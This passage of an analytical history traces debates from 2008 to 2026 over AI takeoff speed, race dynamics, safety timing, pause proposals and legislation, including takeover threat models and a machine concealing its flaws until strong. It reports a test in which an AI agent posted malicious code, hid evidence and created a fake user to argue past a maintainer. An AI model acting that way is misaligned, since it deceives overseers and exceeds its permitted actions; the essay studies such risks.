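On Yudkowsky's view, the first project had to get its machine's goal right before takeoff, while on Hanson's, people could find and repair flaws in weaker machines first. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a later debate on the same question, points out that gradual progress would also be hard to control, because ordinary political and economic competition would decide most of the outcome and no single group could direct it. Hanson also expected rapid change. Judging from earlier jumps in growth, he thought the economy might double about once a month after the next great innovation, making it some 4,000 times larger within a year.

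### The panel at Asilomar

Most leading AI researchers doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion of any kind. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly that alarm about superintelligent machines was premature. The participants talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

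The organizers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genetic material. But they thought their own situation was much less urgent. The biologists had faced very rapid progress and had recently halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's pace disappointing.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term problems. Other groups discussed machines that could explain their reasoning, malicious software that could learn about its victims, and who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected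 harm.

The panelists nevertheless agreed on the value of more research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems." Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public, since the research that would justify reassurance had not yet been done. The interim report gave no probability, and the closest it came to giving a reason was to describe the field's progress as steady and unremarkable.

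One panelist, David McAllester, did not share the general view. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a collection of researchers' statements, he thought it inevitable that machines would design smarter versions of themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. Slow progress had reassured the panel, but Selman now reported that sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

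*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the much longer project of that name back to the panel.

### A model of a race

Suppose researchers did know how to make a machine safe. They might still skip some precautions to finish before a rival. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a mathematical model of this temptation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made these assumptions:

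- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its machine first.
- The winner's machine succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

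A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, begin at the same safety level, *s*, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth *s*, so it gains ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its machine is now less likely to succeed, so it loses ε/2. The gain is larger than the loss whenever *s* is above one half. Each team therefore keeps cutting precautions until *s* reaches one half, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

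In this case, knowing more raises the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability is the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead. The other team could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make winning worthless. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 percent.

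The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, including results for more teams and for lower enmity.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 percent | 80 percent | 0 percent |
| Their own capability | 67 percent | 83 percent | 56 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 67 percent | 83 percent | 42 percent |

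Armstrong and his co-authors recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also favored lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Building trust has the strongest support, because lower enmity between teams never increases the risk in the model. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is more likely to include a very capable team that can be careful and still win.

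The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of their precautions, so it does not necessarily count against the inspections that Joy wanted. The model gives teams no way to promise to be careful and let others check. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

In the model, a team can always make its machine completely safe if it is willing to risk losing the race, and a single team with no rivals would do so. All the danger therefore comes from competition. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build a safe machine at any speed, in which case even a team without rivals could cause a disaster. The model also shows only why teams that know how to be careful might not be, and does not address when anyone should start learning how.

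### When safety work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, considered when to start. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find afterward that another danger was more important, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

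Ord then gave several reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- **Changing course.** If people are putting their effort into the wrong thing, they lose less by finding out sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** Training, influence and better organization are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later, though very rapid growth could weaken a movement or change its values.
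- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, and adding more people does not let anyone skip a stage.

He was least certain about serial depth, because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median date among the most-cited researchers was 2050. He therefore thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. With that much time, compared with the same work done later, specific technical research in 2014 might plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much, while building a movement or improving its direction might be worth ten times as much.

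Fredkin's colleagues had told him to wait until AI was more obviously coming. Ord's case for waiting was more careful, since he wanted people to spend the time preparing. He also allowed for some early technical research, mainly because it would show whether the risk was real and attract other researchers.

After writing the essay, he added another reason, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If the danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra piece of work will matter more. Suppose researchers will have done a total of 100 years of work if superintelligence arrives in 10 years, but 2,000 if it arrives in 30. If the benefit of an extra year of work is proportional to one divided by the total, that year is worth 20 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 10 percent chance, it accounts for more than two thirds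 of the expected benefit of work done now.

A forecaster's best guess of when superintelligence will arrive is therefore a poor guide to when to begin work on controlling it. People who expect it in 30 years can still have good reason to plan much of their technical work around the possibility that it comes in 10.

### Risks of waiting and risks of the transition

The fullest treatment of the subject in these years was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguished two kinds of risk. *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows the longer that condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years than in the next ten. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom treated the arrival of superintelligence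 mainly as a step risk.

Delay increases people's exposure to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if they use the time to prepare. Waiting another year therefore helps only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by roughly as much as it raises the risk from other dangers, and it wouldn't if nobody worked on control during that year.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, includes a challenge to Bostrom's view that the state risks are low. People can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilizations, so something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. Kenzi Amodei argued that this obstacle may lie in humanity's future. If so, it is probably not superintelligence, because a runaway machine that spread between the stars would also be visible. Other dangers, including unknown ones, would then deserve more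 worry, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom thought. But the obstacle may equally be a step that life on Earth has already passed, such as the origin of cells, and a machine could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

Bostrom also wrote that faster computers would bring superintelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. They could also create an overhang, meaning unused capacity, such as cheap computing power, that makes ability jump once someone finds a missing piece. Suppose the missing piece is a program that needs all of today's largest computer to think at human speed. If computing power doubles every two years and nobody finds the program for ten years, the largest computer will be able to run 32 copies on the first day.

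A large overhang would leave people less time to respond during the transition and make it harder to limit how much hardware a machine could reach. Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and Bostrom thought they were less likely to be careful. He saw one possible benefit, that a very fast takeoff might prevent conflict by leaving a single power in charge, but he judged faster hardware to be bad on balance.

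Because of overhang, trying to buy time by slowing only the programs while chips keep improving could make the eventual change more sudden. Slowing the chips as well would avoid this, but it would also deprive people of the other benefits of faster computers. Differential technological development therefore requires deciding which part of AI to slow.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In late 2014, Bostrom's book and warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the subject wide publicity. Many people who built AI systems found this exasperating. The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, worked on it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015) linked to on 27 February, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for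 the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars."

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which reprints the interview, Ng said that people might colonize Mars in a few hundred years and that overpopulation and pollution might then kill many of them there, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now." He saw no realistic path from the software of the time to an evil machine, though he said one might appear in hundreds or thousands of years. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than earlier waves of automation had.

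Ng concluded from the state of machine translation that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. His inference that researchers lacked something in 2015 was reasonable, but it did not show how long they would take to find it. The interviewer asked whether there might be sentient AI in 40 years and noted that Ng did not really answer.

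The comparison with Mars combines two claims, that superintelligence is very far away and that nobody yet knows how to work usefully on its dangers. Ng told the interviewer that a danger so distant left him not knowing how to "productively work on that." The second claim could be true even if superintelligence were fairly close. It is a stronger version of Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it resembles Goertzel's earlier argument that a theory of safety would have to develop alongside working systems.

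But overpopulation is an unusually easy danger to catch in time. Settlers could count their numbers, watch them grow over generations and respond before the problem became severe. Ng's comparison holds only if superintelligence would develop as slowly and visibly. The people he was answering feared that it might not, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated how quickly it would develop.

Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, while admitting that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. Ng later described the fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

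### What 80 researchers expected

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used data to argue that machines were still very limited. He did care about safety, and had proposed rules for software agents with Weld in 1994. He told Inverse that his institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. About 8,000 teams competed, and none scored above 60 percent.

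In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has recognized for long records of achievement. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought people would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, or 41 percent.

| Answer | Share of replies | Approximate number of fellows |
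|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 percent | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5 percent | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5 percent | 54 |
| Never | 25 percent | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

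Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and still thought the danger was serious. Bostrom had asked some of the most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machines, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effects would be bad or catastrophic. The two surveys were consistent on timing, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level machines to reach 50 percent.

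Dafoe and Russell then rejected the idea that people can wait to address a distant danger. By that reasoning, they said, people should also ignore catastrophic climate change. Bostrom's book did not depend on an early date for superintelligence, and he had written that he thought the experts gave too little weight to later dates. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later.

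The Rutherford story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is near, but not that such errors are common, and Good's forecasts had failed in the opposite direction. The better, more general argument is that whether people can wait depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the machine arrives. If superintelligence is 40 years away and control takes 10 years to work out, they can wait 30 years. If control takes 50 years, they are already late. Etzioni's survey provided evidence only about when superintelligence would arrive, and nobody had a good estimate of how long it would take to work out control.

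Even on timing, the survey is imprecise, because the answer most fellows chose covers anything from 26 years to many centuries. It is decent evidence that few experts in 2016 expected superintelligence soon. But 75 percent of those who replied thought it would come, and Dafoe and Russell noted that a headline saying so would have been equally accurate.

In a published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said he and his critics still disagreed on many details. In a later article, which *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes, he suggested several "canaries" that would show it was time to worry, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could formulate learning problems for themselves. Naming these signs in advance is better than simply waiting,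 because people know what to look for, but it depends on having enough time left after the signs appear, which Fredkin had doubted in 1979.

### Whether the jump would be sudden

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who supported work on AI safety, made the most detailed criticism of the older arguments. He thought that many of them relied on a sudden jump in AI abilities that nobody had shown to be likely. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes the claim that machines with general human ability will emerge suddenly from the claim that their abilities will explode after they emerge. People often treated these as one claim, but either could be true without the other, and Garfinkel considered a sudden emergence the less likely of the two.

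In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described a more gradual course. Each year, AI systems learn to do some tasks that previously only people could do, and individual systems also become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be much better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems may surround it. In that case, no single clever machine would suddenly appear in a world that had never seen anything like it.

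Gradual development would give people more time to build institutions. They would also probably see milder versions of each problem, such as a system deceiving its designers in some minor way, before systems became powerful enough for a failure to be disastrous. Garfinkel did not think this would solve everything. People have known about climate change for decades and still have not dealt with it adequately, but he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

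AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports part of his case. AI Impacts found that a single advance seldom produces more than about ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and it considered the arguments that AI would be an exception uncompelling, though "not decisively so." This low base rate is a good reason not to assume a jump, but it is less reassuring if past progress was already very fast, because AI could then advance quickly without one.

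Garfinkel also questioned the argument that machines will probably be dangerous because most of the goals they could have would be dangerous. Most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, he said, but engineers do not choose designs at random. The danger therefore depends on whether the process of building a machine tends to select safe goals. He noted that machine learning could already train systems to do subtle things that nobody could specify exactly, such as recognizing faces, so it might also teach them what people want. These points weaken the argument he questioned, but they do not answer Yudkowsky's worry that a machine might behave well only while that served some other goal.

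Garfinkel still thought AI safety was among the most valuable fields to work in, partly because so few people were working in it. But the newer arguments he found more convincing appeared mostly in a few recent blog posts, and he was uncomfortable that people were changing careers and giving millions of dollars based on them.

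## Proposals to wait until control exists, 2018 to 2026

Garfinkel hoped that gradual progress would let people learn from mild failures before they faced severe ones. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at the AI company OpenAI, had already argued in February 2018 that progress would be gradual, and he expected people to get several years of warning. In November 2026 he asked companies to immediately stop improving their training methods. Between those dates, the old worry about whether machines or control would come first led to a series of demands to wait, whose supporters meant quite different things by control.

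### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in 2018, so even in this "slow" takeoff the economy would grow faster than it ever has.

He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful machine, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse and nearly as useful. Those weaker machines would already have transformed business and war, so the most powerful ones would not suddenly appear in a world like that of 2018. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has large effects sooner.

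Human evolution seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress, because chimpanzees have brains not very different from human ones but no science or industry. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favored skill with technology in chimpanzees, so the ability could jump when a change in the brain happened to allow it. Companies, he argued, aim directly at useful machines and would make the smaller gains along the way.

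Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that natural selection had not selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It had favored skills such as chipping stone axes and outwitting neighbors, and the resulting brain could also build reactors. This suggested to him that a modest change in design can bring ability in many fields at once. He also argued that smooth progress in ability can produce a sudden change in behavior, because a machine has a reason to wait while it can conceal only 95 percent of what it is doing, and a reason to act once it can conceal everything.

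The speed of takeoff affects how much people could learn about control along the way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, the danger would become obvious before it became overwhelming. Researchers could try different safety methods on real systems, and governments could respond. But people would learn mainly about flaws that appear in weak machines, and Yudkowsky was most worried about a flaw that a machine has reason to hide until it is strong. Even a slow takeoff might last only a few years, and Christiano thought people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

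### OpenAI's argument for starting sooner

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which he defended building powerful machines early. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant systems generally smarter than people. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. He thought starting early would leave less unused computing power, so the machines' abilities would grow more gradually, and that companies could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

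OpenAI planned to release a series of stronger systems and learn from each, so that people would less often have only "one shot to get it right." Altman wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He did not think society could or should stop AGI forever, but he expected slowing down at critical moments to be important.

An early start leaves fewer years for safety research before superintelligence, but more of those years with advanced machines to study. Suppose that if companies start now, machines of roughly human ability arrive in 5 years and superintelligence 5 years later. If companies wait, human-level machines arrive in 15 years, but by then chips are so plentiful that superintelligence follows in 1 year. Let a year of safety research on human-level machines be worth *k* years of research done before they exist. Starting now then gives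 the equivalent of 5 + 5*k* years of earlier research and waiting gives 15 + *k*, so starting now is better only if *k* is greater than 2.5.

OpenAI's experience suggests that research on capable models is worth more, but it doesn't show how much more. The argument also assumes that chips will accumulate at the same rate whatever AI companies do. But the success of products such as ChatGPT gave investors a reason to pay for more chips, and by early 2024 Altman was seeking money to expand chip manufacturing. Someone mainly worried about an overhang would not want to do that. ChatGPT also drew competitors into the field, which made coordination harder.

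### A four-year plan to solve control

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) acknowledged that nobody had a way to steer such a machine or keep it from "going rogue," and that one might arrive within the decade. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a machine's answers, and would fail once the machine was much smarter than its judges. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new team, and OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far.

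The team would not try to align a superintelligence directly. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it do much of the remaining work. To make this first researcher trustworthy, the team planned three kinds of work:

1. AI systems would help people evaluate tasks that are hard to judge. The team would also study whether a machine trained on tasks people can check behaves well on tasks they can't.
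2. Automated tools would search the machine's behavior and its internal workings for problems.
3. The team would deliberately train badly behaved machines and see whether its methods caught them.

The last step could expose a weak detection method, but a method that finds every flaw researchers planted may still miss one nobody thought to plant.

Leike said in an interview that year that he did not know how to align a vastly smarter machine, and that perhaps no living person could work it out. He wanted to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation of models, which would then help align the one after. This is the more defensible version of Good's 1965 plan, in which a modestly docile machine helps people control stronger ones. Leike's approach requires each step to be very reliable. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on the right aims and nobody catches the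 failures, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it is about 90 percent.

OpenAI also wrote that, to succeed, the team would have to "convince the machine learning and safety community" that it had found a solution. If the team could not reach very high confidence, OpenAI hoped the team's findings would let others "plan appropriately," but it did not promise to stop building more capable machines.

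The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had come second to shiny products. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said the company had never explained how to calculate the promised 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each year, or almost nothing until the final year. The team's original deadline was July 2027.

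### What people would have to show before going ahead

OpenAI's critics wanted a condition that could stop the work. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* argued that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they were "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable," with more confidence required for systems with greater possible effects. A month earlier, Altman had written that at some point the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of their computing power. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had already come.

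*Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to let others verify the pause. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

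The letter combined a six-month pause with an open-ended condition, and it left unclear what should happen if the experts had not finished by then. No leading company paused, and Musk launched a competitor, xAI, that same year.

It is sensible to demand more confidence as the stakes rise, but a literal version of that rule soon becomes impossible to satisfy. Suppose people accept a 1 percent chance that a system kills a thousand people, which is ten expected deaths. For a system that could kill eight billion, the same limit allows at most a 1 in 800 million chance of failure. Even if every trial were a fair sample of later behavior, testers would need about 2.4 billion trials without a failure to be 95 percent sure the system met that limit. Confidence about superintelligence would therefore have to rest mostly on understanding how the machine works, and people would still have to decide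 how much risk to accept.

The same institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift before there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The statement dropped the six-month limit and put the burden of proof on the builders.

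The first of these conditions is close to OpenAI's own definition of success from 2023, since both require most experts to be convinced. If experts remained unconvinced, OpenAI could have carried on, but under the statement nobody may build the machine. The experts could all be wrong, particularly if machines had hidden their flaws, or a few who never accept any evidence could block a safe machine for decades. The signatories did not say how broad a consensus had to be or who would measure it.

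Public support is separate from control. People might reject even a perfectly obedient superintelligence because they don't want its owners to have so much power or because they prefer that people run the world themselves.

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought its signatories were asking for too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die. Engineers train a modern AI system on data until it performs well, rather than writing its aims themselves, so it may end up with aims they didn't want. Yudkowsky and Soares also thought that people could not solve this problem by trial and error. Researchers can test their methods on a machine too weak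 to kill everyone, but the methods must then work on one that could, and if they fail, nobody will be left to fix them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligent machines. Governments would keep advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor and would forbid research into more efficient AI methods. The threshold for monitoring could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country ran a secret data center and refused to shut it down, they argued, other countries should be prepared to destroy it. In 2008, Yudkowsky had rejected plans that needed everyone's cooperation, but by 2025 he thought no other kind of plan would give people enough time.

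| Proposal | What would stop | When work could resume | What would count as adequate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months, with shared and audited safety rules | Safety beyond a reasonable doubt, with more confidence required for more powerful systems |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When most scientists are convinced and the public strongly supports it | Broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably |
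| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Superintelligence, unmonitored collections of advanced chips and research into more efficient methods | No fixed date or test | An understanding of machine minds far beyond today's, good enough to work the first time |

Yudkowsky and Soares did not list conditions for ending their proposed ban. They compared AI researchers to alchemists, and someone who sees the field that way can't easily say in advance what a mature science will look like. They hoped people with enhanced intelligence might one day develop that science, an idea Yudkowsky had supported since at least 2002. Without such conditions, the ban would be hard to end by mistake, but a government asked to sign the treaty would reasonably want to know what evidence could release it from the ban.

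Anyone drafting a prohibition must also decide which work to forbid before the dangerous machine exists. Vinge had warned that researchers might take the decisive step while adjusting a few settings. The statement's signatories left this difficulty to lawmakers. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed limiting chips, which inspectors can count, though this would also stop a great deal of work that might be harmless.

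### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. In November he gave three lectures in Toronto in a series named after Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it down.

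Hinton told the same audience that wanting what people want is quite different from being intelligent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano illustrated this with a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the website GitHub. When a maintainer of the software got in the way, the agent hid evidence and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. The agent treated a human check as an obstacle to get around, though one case doesn't show how often machines behave like this.

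Christiano gave more precise figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Without a slowdown, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a 10 percent risk implies that a superintelligence built that year would have roughly a 30 percent chance of taking over, and a higher chance in a full-speed race. These are one expert's judgments, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

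Christiano's proposal was narrower than the prohibition the 2025 signatories wanted. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve.

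He was thinking about a later and more dangerous moment, when a company notices during an intelligence explosion that its machines are getting out of control and wants to slow down. If a rival can steal the machines or the methods and continue without it, the company will feel that it cannot stop. Drexler had wanted the leading countries to keep a lead large enough to be careful, and poor security destroys that lead. If a rival can steal everything within two months, the leader is never more than two months ahead, however fast it works.

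This partly answers the usual objection that a pause helps competitors, since a company that cannot keep its discoveries secret loses less by waiting to make them. But Google and the leading Chinese companies also do their own research and could use the time to catch up. Christiano thought a pause reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but admitted that few people shared his view. He wanted to stop work on algorithms but not chip purchases, so a pause could also build up some overhang, though much less in one year than in ten.

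Better security would let people slow down safely, but it would not let them control a superintelligence. Patel (2026), summarizing *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of working. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause on Christiano's terms would at least let people stop to check the solution.

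Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that Christiano could have described much the same future a decade earlier, apart from the timing. In 2018 Christiano had expected weaker systems to give people a few years of warning. He now said that the previous three to six months had looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something very bad happened.

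### Bills in Congress and a British principle

American politicians had begun to take up these demands before Christiano spoke. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require an AI kill switch. Senators expected none of the proposals to advance soon. A day after Stanciuc's report, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies allow.

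By 4 December, Congress had three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
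- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before anyone used them, even within the company.

Testing before internal use matters because a machine that could escape or help build its successor might do so before any public release. Under the MONITOR Act, a company needs approval only to release a model.

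The SAFE AI Act would also let a government testing center require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues think this would effectively let the center ban fully automated AI research. Officials could hold back each increase in ability until oversight caught up, though no company would have to prove that it could control a superintelligence. This is close to what Wiener wanted in 1960, when he wrote that understanding should advance at an equal pace with performance. Whether it works depends on whether officials can measure both understanding and performance, and whether they act even when a company insists that its next model is safe.

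Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the act on the day that comparison appeared, most of the measures would have taken effect in June 2028, about halfway through the three years in which Christiano saw a high risk.

Some of the pressure now comes from the companies and the public. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future." The White House gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A poll by *Transformer*, the newsletter that published the comparison of the bills, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. The poll suggests that the United States is far from meeting the second condition in the 2025 statement,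 strong public support for going ahead.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point." *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he thought AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." He hoped to win international agreement to this principle during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

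The word "always" makes Burnham's principle stricter in one way than the conditions in the 2025 statement, which could allow people to build a superintelligence once they had satisfied the experts and the public. Control would have to last as long as the machines did, through every later generation. That rules out the future Moravec wanted, in which people willingly hand the world to their machine descendants. But a principle like this leaves open what evidence a company must provide and who can stop it, and a company that sincerely believed it had control could sign up without changing anything it does.

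### The case that institutions set the pace

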